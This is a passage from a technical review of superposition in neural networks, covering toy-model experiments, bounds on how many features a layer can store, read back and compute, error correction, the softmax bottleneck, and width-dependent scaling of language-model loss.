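*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) calls the same quantity capacity and proves that its sum over all features is at most the number of dimensions. The sum reaches this limit in every arrangement in the table.

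In a network with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, Elhage and colleagues found that features clustered at the shared fractions in the table. Opposite pairs were especially common over a wide range of sparsity. The 30-dimensional space split into small subspaces at right angles to one another, each with its own pair, triangle or other shape. Features in different subspaces don't interfere, which limits how many errors can add up in one reading.

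The shapes formed by the feature directions resemble solutions to the Thomson problem, which asks how repelling charges spread out on a sphere. The comparison works because, when only one feature is active, the loss from interference depends only on how far apart the directions are. Changing one feature distorts the shape. In a pentagon with p = 0.05, making one feature more common pushed the others away from it. Making it rare enough caused the pentagon to collapse into two pairs of opposite directions, and the network stopped representing the rare feature.

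Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI independently reproduced many of these results, so the results are unlikely to come from a programming error. But unfinished training can look like superposition, because rare features appear in few training batches and the network learns them slowly. Bal trained a network with 20 features and 20 dimensions, where no feature needs to share a dimension. At p = 0.01, most features seemed to share after 1,500 training steps, but none did after 8,000.

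Bal's measurements of sharing call for some caution because the formula for dimensionality omits the scaling of ŵᵢ. With that formula, 160 always-active features each appear to have their own dimension in a 20-dimensional layer, which is impossible because the features' dimensionalities can't sum to more than 20.

#### From directions to neurons

Rotating h, like rotating the residual stream, leaves the output unchanged, so these shapes can't be used to study individual neurons. Elhage and colleagues therefore added a ReLU to h. In networks with 10 features and 5 neurons, each neuron represented a single feature when the features were common, and neurons began to represent several as sparsity increased. At some levels of sparsity, the same network contained both types of neuron.

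A weakness of this variant, as its designers point out, is that the task is still only to copy the input, so the extra ReLU is a hindrance. If the neurons have biases, training makes those biases positive so that the ReLUs have no effect. The experiment shows that sharing can produce polysemantic neurons, but not how neurons behave when a task needs their nonlinearity.

### When sharing is optimal in a quadratic model

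Scherlis and colleagues replaced the ReLU with squaring, which let them calculate the best allocation of dimensions exactly. Their network's target is a single number, the weighted sum of squares Σᵢ vᵢfᵢ², rather than a copy of its input. Here vᵢ is the importance of feature i. Each of the m neurons squares a weighted sum of the features, and the output is the sum of these squares plus a constant. The vector wᵢ contains feature i's weights into the neurons.

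For independent features with mean 0 and variance 1, they proved that with the best constant the expected squared error is

(κ − 1) Σᵢ (|wᵢ|² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σ_{i≠j} (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

The first term is the error in each feature's own contribution, and the second is the error from overlap between features. Their relative weight depends on the kurtosis κ, here the average of fᵢ⁴, which is large when most of a feature's variation comes from rare, large values. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. If a feature is active with probability p and its active values are uniformly distributed around zero, its kurtosis is 9/(5p), which exceeds 3 when p is below 0.6 and is 36 at p = 0.05. As features become sparser, neglecting one adds more error relative to letting it overlap with others.

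The best allocation depends on a threshold λ, which is set by the number of dimensions and the importance of all the features. A feature should share dimensions only if

2λ/(κ − 1) < vᵢ < λ

If κ is 3 or less, the lower limit is at least as high as the upper one, so features don't share dimensions. Each extra fraction of a dimension then helps a feature at least as much as the previous fraction did, so the best allocation gives the most important features a whole dimension each and the rest none. If κ is above 3, each extra fraction helps less than the previous one, and dividing dimensions among several features becomes worthwhile.

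Suppose a network has six features and three neurons at p = 0.05, and five of the features are equally important. The formulas imply that the sixth should share a dimension if it is between about 0.09 and 2.3 times as important as each of the others. The network should ignore the sixth feature if it is less important than that, and give it a full dimension if it is more important.

In both the quadratic model and the ReLU model, sharing requires sparsity and favours features of middling importance. But when Scherlis and colleagues trained the ReLU model with six features in three dimensions, a feature could share even if it was orders of magnitude more important than the others, which never happened in the quadratic model. The quadratic model also puts all its sharing features into one large group instead of separate pairs and polygons. The kurtosis threshold of 3 is therefore proven only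 for one model and one loss, and nobody has shown that it predicts which features share dimensions in a language model.

### Storing examples or features

All the ReLU experiments described so far used an unlimited supply of fresh inputs. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of network on fixed datasets of different sizes. Each example had 10,000 features, each active with probability p = 0.001, so about ten were active per example. They scaled every example to the same length, and the network had to compress it to two dimensions.

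With a small dataset, the feature directions looked disordered, but the compressed examples formed a regular polygon with one corner per example. The network was treating each training example as a feature. This suits superposition well, because each input is a single example and two examples rarely share an active feature. With a large dataset, five of the 10,000 features formed a pentagon and the network largely ignored the rest. Those five directions also work on new inputs, whereas a memorised example helps only if it appears again.

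Between these two regimes, the error on new inputs rose and then fell as the dataset grew, and the network's weights were hard to interpret. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023) later traced this middle regime to training that had failed to find the best solution. With better-tuned training, memorising gave the lowest training error up to about 500,000 examples, whereas general features had seemed to take over at roughly 10,000. As the dataset approached 500,000 examples, the network memorised clusters of similar examples instead of single ones.

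In a comment on the original experiments, Adam Jermyn found that, at several levels of sparsity, general features appeared once each feature occurred about ten times in the dataset. The later result weakens this as a general rule, because each feature would appear about 500 times in 500,000 examples if p was still 0.001. Ten occurrences seems to be the point at which that particular training procedure found general features, rather than the point at which they became the better solution.

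The experiments suggest that training on broad text should favour representing general features over individual passages. In a corpus of a trillion tokens, a feature active on one token in 100,000 occurs ten million times, in many combinations with other features, while most long passages occur once. A model may be unable to separate a feature that occurs only a few times from the passages that contain it.

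Repeated text could be an exception. When Jermyn included one example five times in a dataset of 30,000, the network stored that example in place of a fifth general feature, alongside the other four. A language model might likewise store often-copied passages, such as software licences, alongside general features. In both cases the storage could involve superposition, so evidence that a model stores many things in a layer doesn't show that those things are general features.

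### What does not transfer to language models

The toy network receives its features as input, one number per feature, whereas a language model receives tokens and must learn which properties of a text are useful and how to compute them. Whether a text is sarcastic, for instance, isn't written in any one token. The toy experiments therefore show how a network stores features it is given, but not which features a language model will learn or how many.

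The experimenters also choose to have more features than dimensions, such as 20 features in 5 dimensions or 400 in 30, and they set how sparse the features are. The networks show that training can pack features into fewer dimensions under those conditions. The claim that text creates the same conditions in a language model needs separate evidence.

Independence matters just as much, because the shared error is 2p² only if two features are active together purely by chance. Features of text are often correlated, and correlated features are arranged differently even in the toy model.

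The toy network has to reproduce every feature's value, each weighted by a fixed importance. A language model uses its features to predict tokens, so an error in one feature may change the predicted word in one sentence and make no difference in another. Later layers may correct or amplify the error, and they read the activations with their own weights, whereas the toy network reads features with the same directions it used to store them.

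Elhage and colleagues expect real networks to show superposition and to contain both single-feature and polysemantic neurons. They are much less sure that the geometry will carry over. The regular polygons appear when all features are equally common, equally important and independent, which is unlikely in a language model.

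## How many features a layer can store, read back and compute

The toy experiments show that training can pack features into shared dimensions, but they don't show how many features a layer as wide as a language model's could hold. The number depends on what the network has to do with the features. Storing them takes little width if the information only has to be present. Reading them back with a fixed linear map takes more width, and computing many new features from them is subject to separate limits.

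### Storing features in nearly orthogonal directions

A layer of width m has room for far more than m directions at nearly right angles. For d feature directions of length 1, with d larger than m, Shi and colleagues give a lower limit on the total squared overlap:

Σ_{i≠j} (wᵢ · wⱼ)² ≥ d(d − m)/m

This follows from the d × d table of all the dot products. The diagonal contains d ones, so the table's eigenvalues add up to d. At most m of them can be nonzero, because the directions span at most m dimensions. The sum of the squared eigenvalues equals the sum of the squared entries. That sum is smallest when the m eigenvalues are equal, which gives d²/m. Subtracting the d ones on the diagonal leaves at least d(d − m)/m for the sum of the squared dot products between different directions.

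The largest overlap can't be smaller than the average one. Dividing the total by the d(d − 1) off-diagonal entries and taking the square root therefore gives the Welch bound:

max |wᵢ · wⱼ| ≥ √((d − m)/(m(d − 1)))

For a million features in 4,096 dimensions, the largest overlap between any two must be at least about 0.016, which corresponds to an angle of 89.1° instead of 90°. Random directions typically overlap by about the same amount, 1/64, but a few of the half a trillion pairs will overlap by about 0.11 by chance.

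The number of directions that fit grows exponentially with the width and depends heavily on how much overlap is acceptable. A calculation by Garg and colleagues, for directions with random coordinates of ±1/√m in m dimensions, guarantees about 28,000 directions in 4,096 dimensions if every overlap must be below 0.1, and about 6 × 10¹⁷ if the limit is 0.2.

Small overlaps between pairs of features can still add up to a large error. If 100 features with random directions are active at value 1, their contributions to the reading of another feature have random signs and partly cancel. The typical error is √(100/4,096), or about 0.16. If a reading above 0.5 counts as "active", an absent feature is falsely detected when its error is more than 3.2 times the typical size, which happens for about 0.07% of absent features. A million features would give roughly 700 false detections alongside the 100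 real ones. With only ten active features, as in the earlier example, there would be almost no false detections.

The layer may still hold the information despite the false detections. Specifying which 100 of a million features are active takes about 1,470 bits. Even if each of the 4,096 coordinates could take only two distinguishable values, the layer could hold 4,096 bits. A better decoder might therefore identify the active features more accurately than a simple dot product does.

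### Reading them back

Garg and colleagues proved that a layer width of order k² log d is enough for one linear readout to recover all d features to within an error ε, on every input with at most k active features whose values lie between −1 and 1. "Of order" means up to a constant factor, which here depends on ε.

The proof uses random directions. If every overlap is below ε/k, then k active features can cause a total error of at most ε, even if all their contributions have the same sign. Keeping the overlaps this small requires a width proportional to k²/ε² times the logarithm of the number of features.

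No other choice of directions and readouts can work in a much narrower layer, because a width of order (k²/log k) log(d/k) is necessary. Below that width, at least one feature's readout picks up a contribution larger than ε/k in magnitude from each of at least 2k other features. At least k of these contributions have the same sign, so an input that activates those k features produces an error above ε.

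A linear readout can succeed even when all feature directions point almost the same way. Garg and colleagues construct such a layer by adding one long vector to every feature direction and another long vector, nearly at right angles to the first, to every readout vector. The added vectors barely affect the readings. If all the vectors must have lengths close to 1, however, the feature directions have to be nearly orthogonal.

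#### Why sparse optimisation needs less width

Methods from compressed sensing, a field that recovers sparse signals from few measurements, need a much smaller width. With suitable feature directions, such as random ones, a width of order k log(d/k) is enough to recover the values of any k active features exactly. The decoder computes the list of feature values with the smallest sum of absolute values among all those that would produce the activation h.

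Both results can be true of the same stored vector because they concern different decoders. A linear readout estimates each feature separately with weights fixed in advance, so its estimates include interference from whichever other features are active. If only "French" is active and its direction has an overlap of 0.1 with that of "legal text", a readout along the second direction gives 0.1 for "legal text". Sparse optimisation estimates all features together, so it can attribute the whole activation to "French" and remove the interference.

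A transformer's neurons apply a nonlinear function after their linear readout, but Garg and colleagues proved that a bias and a ReLU don't substantially reduce the width needed in the worst case. If an input without the feature gives a higher reading than an input with it, no increasing function can reverse their order.

This is consistent with the example of two features in one dimension, where a ReLU raised the recovery score from 1/2 to nearly 1. That score was an average over inputs. The ReLU still failed when both features were active, but this happened too rarely to affect the average much. The worst-case result requires success on those inputs too.

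#### When a few failures are acceptable

In practice, a language model can do well without reading every possible combination of features correctly. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, asked how wide a layer with random directions must be for a linear readout to succeed with high probability on any one fixed set of k active features. If there is no other noise and the allowed probability of failure is δ, a sufficient width is

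m ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2d/δ)

The requirement grows with k instead of k² because the interference terms have random signs. Their sum typically grows with √k, while the worst-case guarantee has to allow for all k terms adding up. For a million features and an error of at most 1/2, the formulas give these widths:

| Decoder and guarantee | 10 active features | 100 active features |
|---|---|---|
| Linear readout, every input | 22,100 | 2.2 million |
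| Linear readout, 99% probability for a fixed set of active features | 1,530 | 15,300 |
| Sparse optimisation, every input (k ln(d/k), without its constant factor) | 115 | 920 |

With 100 active features, the worst-case construction needs more dimensions than there are features, so giving each feature its own dimension would take fewer. The probabilistic guarantee shows that 4,096 dimensions are enough for ten active features but doesn't cover 100, which is consistent with the estimate of 700 false detections.

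Vompa tested the theory by simulating layers with 64 to 512 dimensions, 512 to 4,096 features and 2 to 24 active features, running 40,000 trials for each combination. A Gaussian approximation of the interference predicted the failure rate well when failures were rare. If the layer contains other noise, the noise and the interference together must stay within the same error allowance.

The guarantee requires the directions to be random and independent of which features occur together. If a model gives overlapping directions to features that often appear in the same text, their interference no longer has random signs. The interference could then be worse than the formula predicts, or could help the readout if the presence of one feature tends to be evidence for the other.

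### Computing new features with shared neurons

A network also has to compute new features from the ones it has stored. For example, "French legal text" is the AND of "French" and "legal text", so it is active only when both are. A single threshold unit can compute it by adding the readings of the two features and checking whether the sum exceeds 3/2.

*The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how wide a layer with random directions must be for such units to compute the AND of every pair of features. It uses two criteria for success. The first is that the expected number of wrong outputs approaches zero, and the second is that the probability of every output being right approaches one. The first can require a wider layer because one misread feature causes errors in many of the ANDs that use it, so a few rare inputs can produce enough errors to raise the average.

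When d is vastly larger than k, the required width is between 2 and 16 times k ln d, depending on the criterion and on whether the threshold is 3/2 or optimised. For a million features with 100 active, the fuller formulas give about 20,600 to 29,500 dimensions. The simplified range would be about 2,800 to 22,100, but 100 isn't small enough for the simplification to hold.

These widths count only the dimensions of the stored vector. Each AND still has its own threshold unit, and a million features form about 500 billion pairs. To compute that many ANDs with fewer neurons, a network has to share neurons among them, which is called computation in superposition.

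#### The universal-AND construction

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, showed how a single layer can compute the AND of every pair of d binary features with far fewer neurons than pairs. In the simplest version, each feature arrives as a separate input, so only the computation is in superposition:

1. Connect each neuron to a random group of inputs, with weight 1. Each input has the same small probability q of being in a neuron's group.
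2. Give each neuron a bias of −1 and a ReLU. Its output is then the number of active inputs in its group minus one, or zero if none are active.
3. To read the AND of two inputs, average the outputs of all neurons connected to both.

Suppose there are 1,000 inputs and 10,000 neurons, and q is 0.05. The inputs form 499,500 pairs, and the average pair shares 10,000 × 0.05², or 25, neurons. If both inputs of a pair are active and nothing else is, each of these neurons outputs 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so their average is 1. If only one of the two is active, each of them outputs 1 − 1 = 0.

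Other active inputs cause interference. Suppose one input of the pair is active, along with an unrelated third input. About 5% of the pair's shared neurons are also connected to the third input, and those neurons output 1. The reading is then about 0.05 instead of 0, which is still easy to tell apart from 1.

With so many pairs, some could share too few neurons or be unusually exposed to interference. Hänni and colleagues choose q = log² d/√m, which makes the groups of shared neurons large enough that the probability of either failure is negligible. For a fixed number of active features, the layer then needs a width of order log⁸ d/ε² to keep every error below ε.

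If the inputs are themselves in superposition, the layer needs more neurons. Up to logarithmic factors, the paper's theorem gives a width of √d/ε², while its abstract gives d^(2/3). A rough estimate for random directions supports the larger figure, d^(2/3). Each neuron adds up the readings of about dq inputs, and each reading has an error of about 1/√m, so the total error is about √(dq/m). Since q is about 1/√m, the total error stays small only if m is larger than about d^(2/3).

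#### How large the bounds are at real sizes

A power of log d, where d is the number of features, eventually grows more slowly than the number of feature pairs, but d may have to be very large first. Shi and colleagues point out that log₂⁸ d is about 25 billion for a million features. That is a twentieth of the number of neurons needed for one per pair, but millions of times the width of any language model's layer. At 100,000 features, it is about 5.8 billion, which is more than the 5 billion pairs.

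These figures leave out the constant factor and the 1/ε², and the first would be 19 times smaller with natural logarithms, so they aren't estimates of what a real network needs. A construction might also work well at much smaller sizes than its proof requires, especially if a few errors are acceptable.

#### The limit set by the number of parameters

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, considered a more flexible task. A network receives d features in superposition and must compute a particular ordered list of d′ ANDs, with the outputs also in superposition. The same architecture must be able to compute any such list, given the right parameters.

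A counting argument gives a lower bound on the network's width, m. A list of d′ ANDs can be put in d′! different orders, and each order needs different parameter values. Distinguishing the orders takes log₂(d′!) bits, or on the order of d′ log d′. If the network has a fixed number of m × m weight matrices and a fixed number of bits per weight, its parameters hold on the order of m² bits, so m must be at least on the order of √(d′ log d′). A version of the bound holds even if the network makes mistakes on almost half of a specified set of inputs.

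Adler and Shavit also constructed a network that comes close to this limit, with a width of order √d′ log d′. It computes any such list without error when at most two inputs are active. For inputs that appear in few ANDs, they assign each AND its own random set of neurons and send both of the AND's inputs to that set. Hänni and colleagues instead assign a random set of neurons to each input and rely on the overlaps between the sets.

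The lower bound implies that a layer of width m can compute at most on the order of m²/log m new features. For a width of 4,096, that is about 1.4 million, ignoring the constant factor. The number of features a layer can store grows exponentially with its width, so a network could reach its limit on computing features long before its limit on storing them.

The universal-AND layer can be far narrower than the square root of the number of ANDs it computes without violating Adler and Shavit's bound. It always computes the same complete set, so its neurons don't have to encode which ANDs are wanted. The readout selects those, and Hänni and colleagues don't count the readout. The bound also doesn't apply to a network built for one particular list, which may have a pattern that makes it easy to describe.

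Adler and Shavit's construction must be much wider when many features are active. With k active features, its width increases by a factor of order k2ᵏ log d. The factor 2ᵏ is about 1,000 for ten active features and 10³⁰ for 100.

### Why errors pile up and how a network could remove them

A layer that computes in superposition produces slightly wrong values, such as 0.97 instead of 1 or 0.04 instead of 0. The next layer takes these values as inputs and adds its own interference. If each layer tripled the error, an initial error of 0.01 would grow to 0.81 after four more layers, and present features would no longer be distinguishable from absent ones.

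Hänni and colleagues require the value read for each feature to stay within ε of its true value. A threshold that separates inputs with the feature from inputs without it isn't enough, because the gap between the two groups may be arbitrarily small. They give an example of two features that can each be separated by a threshold, although no single MLP layer can make their AND separable.

A correction step uses the fact that the features are binary. Since the true value is either 0 or 1, the network can push each reading towards the nearer of the two. For a reading z, two ReLUs are enough:

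2 ReLU(z − 1/4) − 2 ReLU(z − 3/4)

This is exactly 0 for any reading up to 1/4 and exactly 1 for any reading from 3/4 upwards, so small errors disappear.

Correcting each feature separately would take two neurons per feature, which defeats the purpose of superposition, so features have to share neurons for the correction too. Hänni and colleagues state that one layer of width m can reduce the errors of up to about m^1.5 features at once, ignoring logarithmic factors, if the errors are already small. For a width of 4,096, m^1.5 is about 262,000.

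A network of width about d^(2/3)k² could carry out a long computation on d binary features by alternating computing layers with correction layers, but it would need twice as many layers. This would work for all but a negligible fraction of sparse inputs. Shi and colleagues caution that the argument is a proof sketch with draft supporting material. Adler and Shavit's networks also round values between steps, and because the rounding is exact, errors don't accumulate however many steps there are.

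Rounding only works if the network can distinguish correct values from errors. If a feature can take any value between 0 and 1, a reading of 0.2 might be interference or a weak but real signal. Proofs for binary features therefore provide little information about continuous ones, although *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) cites experiments that found signs of error correction in large language models.

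### Whether training finds such solutions

A proof that suitable weights exist doesn't show that training will find them. *Toy Models of Superposition*, by Elhage and colleagues, reports an early case in which training succeeded. They trained a small network to output the absolute value of each of many sparse features. Without sharing, this takes two ReLU neurons per feature, but the network learned to share neurons between features. In one arrangement they traced, one neuron wrongly raised an unrelated output, a second neuron pushed that output below zero, and the final ReLU set it to zero.

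Later attempts show that such results can easily be misleading. Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 sparse inputs. An obvious solution without superposition computes 50 of them perfectly and outputs zero for the rest. Each omitted feature then has an average squared error of 1/6 when active, so the average over all features is 1/12, or about 0.083. The trained network had a lower loss, so it appeared to compute more functions than it had neurons.

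Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found another explanation in the network's design. Braun and colleagues had first mapped the 100 inputs to random directions in a 1,000-dimensional residual stream. The network had to output ReLU(x) + x, and a direct connection was supposed to supply the x. Because the random directions overlapped slightly, this connection also mixed the inputs with one another. The neurons had to correct the mixing, so their actual target was

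y = ReLU(x) + Mx

where M is a fixed matrix that depends on the overlaps. The advantage depended on this linear term. When Bhagat and colleagues set M to zero, the network no longer beat the simple solution on sparse inputs. A network that had trained with the mixing term lost its advantage as soon as they continued its training without it. The loss also fell as they made the entries of M larger, up to a typical size of about 0.03.

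They did not fully work out what the network had learned. A set of weights they derived from M alone also beat the simple solution but didn't reach the trained network's loss. Even so, the experiments remove the reason for thinking that this network computes in superposition.

#### Changing the loss

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the direct connection, and with it the mixing term, in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*. In this experiment, described earlier, the network shared its neurons among all 100 functions when trained to minimize the fourth power of the error, but not when trained to minimize squared error.

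Suppose half of the features have an error of 1 and the others have none. The average squared error and the average fourth power of the error are then both 0.5. If every feature has an error of 0.8 instead, the average squared error rises to 0.64, but the average fourth power falls to 0.41. Squared error therefore favours neglecting half of the features, while the fourth power favours spreading the error among all of them.

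To measure how evenly the errors were spread across features, the researchers divided the standard deviation of the errors by their mean. This ratio was 0.999 with squared error and between 0.028 and 0.046 with the five higher powers they tried, which ranged from 2.5 to 8.

In the network trained with the fourth power, each feature activates its own small combination of neurons, and 10 to 12 features share each neuron. A feature's input weights are around 0.34 for neurons in its combination and around −0.02 for all others, with a clear gap between the two groups. The output weights roughly invert this code.

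The researchers tested whether the combination of neurons identifies the feature by placing one feature's activation values on another feature's neurons. In every pair they tested, the network's largest output switched to the second feature. They then replaced the network's weights with a simplified version that used only the combinations and three adjustable numbers. The simplified version's loss was 1.13 times that of the trained network, compared with about 28 times for the solution that ignores half of the features.

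This is good evidence that a small network can learn to compute in superposition, and the code it learns resembles the random groups of Hänni and colleagues. But the network has only one layer and computes one simple function for each feature, and its outputs are systematically too small because smaller outputs limit interference. Heimersheim is an author of all three papers, so the dispute is partly researchers correcting their own earlier work.

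#### Possible, learned and used

A linear probe may be able to read a combination of features, such as "French legal text", from a language model's activations even if the model never uses that combination. Hänni and colleagues proved that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights makes the AND of every pair of sparse features linearly readable, so a successful probe may be detecting only a by-product. To show that the model computes with the feature, researchers need to change the feature and test whether later layers respond as expected.

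The proofs show that networks can compute more features than they have neurons, at least when the features are binary and few are active at once. They don't settle whether language models learn to do this, because language models are trained with a loss other than squared or fourth-power error and learn functions far more varied than ANDs and ReLUs. Answering that question requires studying trained models.

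## Token directions at the output layer and the effect of width on loss

At its output layer, GPT-2 small has 50,257 unembedding vectors, one for each token in its vocabulary. The model's width is 768, so at most 768 of these vectors can be at right angles to one another. By the Welch bound, at least two of them must overlap by 0.036 or more after scaling to length 1, which corresponds to an angle of about 88°. These limits hold whatever the model has learned, but it is less clear how the overlap affects the model's features and its loss.

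### The softmax bottleneck

A width smaller than the vocabulary also limits which predictions a model can make. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*, derived the limit from a table of token scores with one row per context and one column per token. Each entry is the dot product of the context's final vector h and the token's vector u, so the whole table is a product of two matrices:

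S = HUᵀ

Every column of S is a weighted sum of the m columns of H, so the rank of S, the largest number of linearly independent columns it has, is at most m.

Let A be the table of true log probabilities, assuming that every token has some chance of following every context. Adding the same number to every score in a row leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so the model is exactly right when S equals A up to one constant per row. Such constants change the rank by at most 1. A model that is right for every context therefore needs

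m ≥ rank(A) − 1

If the width is smaller, at least one context gets wrong probabilities, however good the earlier layers are.

Yang and colleagues hypothesize that A has a high rank for natural language, but unlike the limit itself, this has not been proved. "Korea" often follows "north" in news about international politics but rarely in a textbook on American history, and they expect many such dependencies to add up to a high rank. To get around the limit, they averaged several softmax distributions for each context, since the logarithm of an average is not a linear function of h. On Penn Treebank, a small collection of English text, this reduced a model's loss by about 0.05 nats with slightly fewer parameters. The result fits the hypothesis, though the averaging may also help for other reasons.

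The limit matters less if the model only has to get the most likely token right. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, proved that two dimensions are enough to give that token its correct probability to any precision, for a vocabulary of any size. If all the token vectors lie on a circle, a final vector that points at one token gives it the highest score, and lengthening the final vector raises that token's probability towards 1. With 50,257 evenly spaced tokens, though, the final vector would have to be about 700 million times as long as a token vector to reach 99%, which is too long to be practical.

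### Tokens can overlap because they share meaning

Overlapping token vectors don't show that a model's abstract features are in superposition. Suppose a model has one dimension for gender and one for royalty:

king = (1, 1), queen = (−1, 1), man = (1, −1), woman = (−1, −1)

Four token vectors share two dimensions, so some of them must overlap. But the directions for gender and royalty are at right angles, and a linear readout recovers both without error. Similarly, the vectors for 50,257 tokens might be combinations of fewer than 768 properties, each with its own dimension, and these properties might be like the word categories that Zhao and Thrampoulidis found.

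*Revisiting the Architectures like Pointer Networks* uses these four words as an example of how similarities between token vectors can prevent a model from giving the right probabilities.

 The vectors for "king" and "woman" have the same sum as those for "queen" and "man", so the softmax formula gives

P(king) × P(woman) = P(queen) × P(man)

If "king" and "woman" are equally likely, neither can have a probability above 25%, even in a sentence where "queen" and "man" make no sense. *Revisiting the Architectures like Pointer Networks to Efficiently Improve the Next Word* (2023) notes that the problem also affects other groups of words whose vectors lie in a small subspace.

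### Weak and strong superposition in a toy model

The loss of language models falls roughly as a power of their size, a relationship called a scaling law. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) proposed that overlap between directions is an important cause. They used the toy model of Elhage and colleagues with features that were equally important but differed in frequency, and with an average of one active feature per input.

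They controlled how many features the network stored by changing the weight decay, which normally shrinks the weights a little at every training step. With positive weight decay, the network stored roughly as many features as it had dimensions and dropped the rarer ones. With negative weight decay, which they designed to push every feature vector towards length 1, the network gave every feature a direction. They call the first case weak superposition and the second strong superposition. The terms describe how many features have long vectors, not whether a decoder can recover the features' values.

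Under weak superposition, the loss comes mainly from the features the network drops, so it depends on how common those features are. Suppose the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1. If the network stores the m most common features and there are far more in total, the combined frequency of the rest falls as 1/m^(α−1). At α = 1.2, doubling the width would reduce the loss by only 13%. In networks with 10,240 features and widths from 8 to 1,024, the loss followed a power law only when the feature frequencies did.

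Under strong superposition, the loss comes from interference. The squared coordinates of a unit vector in m dimensions add up to 1, so they average 1/m. If one of the axes points along a second unit vector, the dot product of the two vectors, or their overlap, is one of these coordinates. The squared overlap of random directions therefore averages 1/m. An active feature shifts the reading of every other feature by an error proportional to their overlap, so the squared error should also fall as 1/m. Liu and colleagues argue that the bias and the ReLU don't change this exponent, but they did not solve the model exactly.

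Their simulations agree with the argument. The fitted exponents were 1.01 ± 0.05 when feature frequencies fell exponentially with rank, 1.0 ± 0.1 when they followed a power law with α = 1.2, and 0.89 ± 0.05 when they fell linearly.

#### When frequencies fall steeply

The prediction changes when a few features are much more common than the rest. At most m(m + 1)/2 directions can all have equal overlaps with one another, and the trained networks gave roughly the m²/2 most common features nearly even spacing. Rarer features were crowded together, with overlaps that barely shrank as the width grew. The combined frequency of all features beyond rank m²/2 falls as 1/m^(2(α−1)). Across the simulations, the exponent was approximately

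max{1, 2(α − 1)}

The exponent therefore stays near 1 up to α = 1.5 and then rises. At α = 1.75 the exponent would be 1.5, so doubling the width would reduce the loss by 65%.

This rule is an empirical observation that has not been proved. When a loss is the sum of two terms, the term that falls more slowly normally dominates at large widths, but the rule uses the faster one. Liu and colleagues suggest that training shifts the error between common and rare features, but they can't predict where the change occurs. When they made the networks wide enough for m²/2 to exceed the number of features, the exponent still rose when feature frequencies fell off steeply, but by less than the rule predicts. GPT-2 small is in that range if its tokens are the features, because 768²/2 is about 295,000, which exceeds its vocabulary size.

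### From storing some features to storing all

Weight decay is an artificial way of choosing between the two regimes. Guo and colleagues found that width and sparsity also determine whether a network stores all its features. They trained networks with 10,000 equally common features, of which 50 were active on average. As the width grew, the fraction of features stored rose continuously to 1.

The transition results from a trade-off. Dropping a feature causes an error that doesn't depend on the width. Storing it causes interference, which increases with the number of active features k and decreases with the width. For d features, the two costs become comparable at a critical width of order

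m* ~ k ln(d/k)

For the feature values in these experiments, the constant factor in the asymptotic formula is 1. The critical width is therefore about 265 when 50 of 10,000 features are active, and about 460 when 100 are active. The width that sparse optimisation needs to recover k active features follows a formula of the same form.

Well below the critical width, the loss is roughly proportional to k and depends little on the width. Well above it, the loss is approximately proportional to

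(k²/m) ln(d/k)

The 1/m law applies only when the layer is wide enough to store all the features. Even the narrow networks stored more features than they had dimensions, so superposition occurred both below and above that width.

Guo and colleagues derived these formulas by treating interference as normally distributed noise, and their simulations followed the predicted trends. Uneven feature frequencies lowered the loss but raised the critical width, because the network stored the rarest features last. The theory covers only moderately uneven frequencies and depends on the linear representation hypothesis.

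Guo and colleagues cite some related evidence from language models. Sarkar and Deka (2026) trained narrow models to imitate a larger language model. In models below a critical width of the same form, the loss stopped improving at a floor, which Sarkar and Deka attributed to dropped features.

### Measurements on open language models

Liu and colleagues compared language models with the toy model by treating each token as a feature and its unembedding vector as the feature's direction. They examined models from four open families (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia) with about 70 million to 72 billion parameters.

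In all the models, every token vector had a length above zero, and the average length depended little on model size. When the vectors were scaled to length 1, their average squared overlap fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the model's width, but the data were too noisy for the researchers to fit a line. Token frequencies followed a power law with an exponent close to 1, well below the 1.5 at which the prediction changes.

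These measurements are weaker evidence for strong superposition than they may seem. A token with a zero vector would always have a score of zero, which still gives it a positive probability, so even a rare token needs a nonzero vector for the model to make it unlikely. Random vectors would also have an average squared overlap of 1/m, so this average can't show that training arranged the vectors efficiently.

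The toy model uses squared error, while language models use cross-entropy. To connect them, Liu and colleagues considered a final vector that points exactly at the correct token. If its dot products with the other token vectors are small, each term in the softmax can be approximated by

eˣ ≈ 1 + x + x²/2

The x² terms are the squared overlaps, which average 1/m. The argument assumes that neither the lengths of the token vectors nor the sum of the x terms depends on the width. It also leaves out any errors from earlier layers in computing the final vector.

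The researchers then measured each model's loss on four text datasets and fitted

L = C/m^a + L₀

The fit used the same C and a for all models but a separate constant L₀ for each combination of model family and dataset. The fitted exponent a was 0.91 ± 0.04. The exponent inferred from published results for Chinchilla, a set of models that DeepMind trained to study scaling, was similar, at 0.88 ± 0.06.

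Suppose the width-limited part of a model's loss is 0.4 nats. Doubling the width reduces it to 0.2 nats if the exponent is 1, or to 0.4/2^0.91, about 0.213 nats, if the exponent is 0.91. After three doublings, it is 0.05 nats with the first exponent and about 0.06 nats with the second. The total loss falls by a smaller percentage because L₀ doesn't change. Doubling the width at constant depth roughly quadruples the number of parameters in the layers.

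### Separating width from depth

In these model families, wider models usually have more layers too, so when a fit includes only width, the effect measured for width can include the effect of depth. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that both width and depth contribute to the measured exponent.

Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues later addressed this problem in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) by fitting separate terms for width, depth and the amount of training data to about 200 reconstructed Chinchilla results. The width exponent was 0.98 ± 0.08 and the depth exponent 1.2 ± 0.3. This is better evidence for a 1/m term than the original fit, although it doesn't identify the cause.

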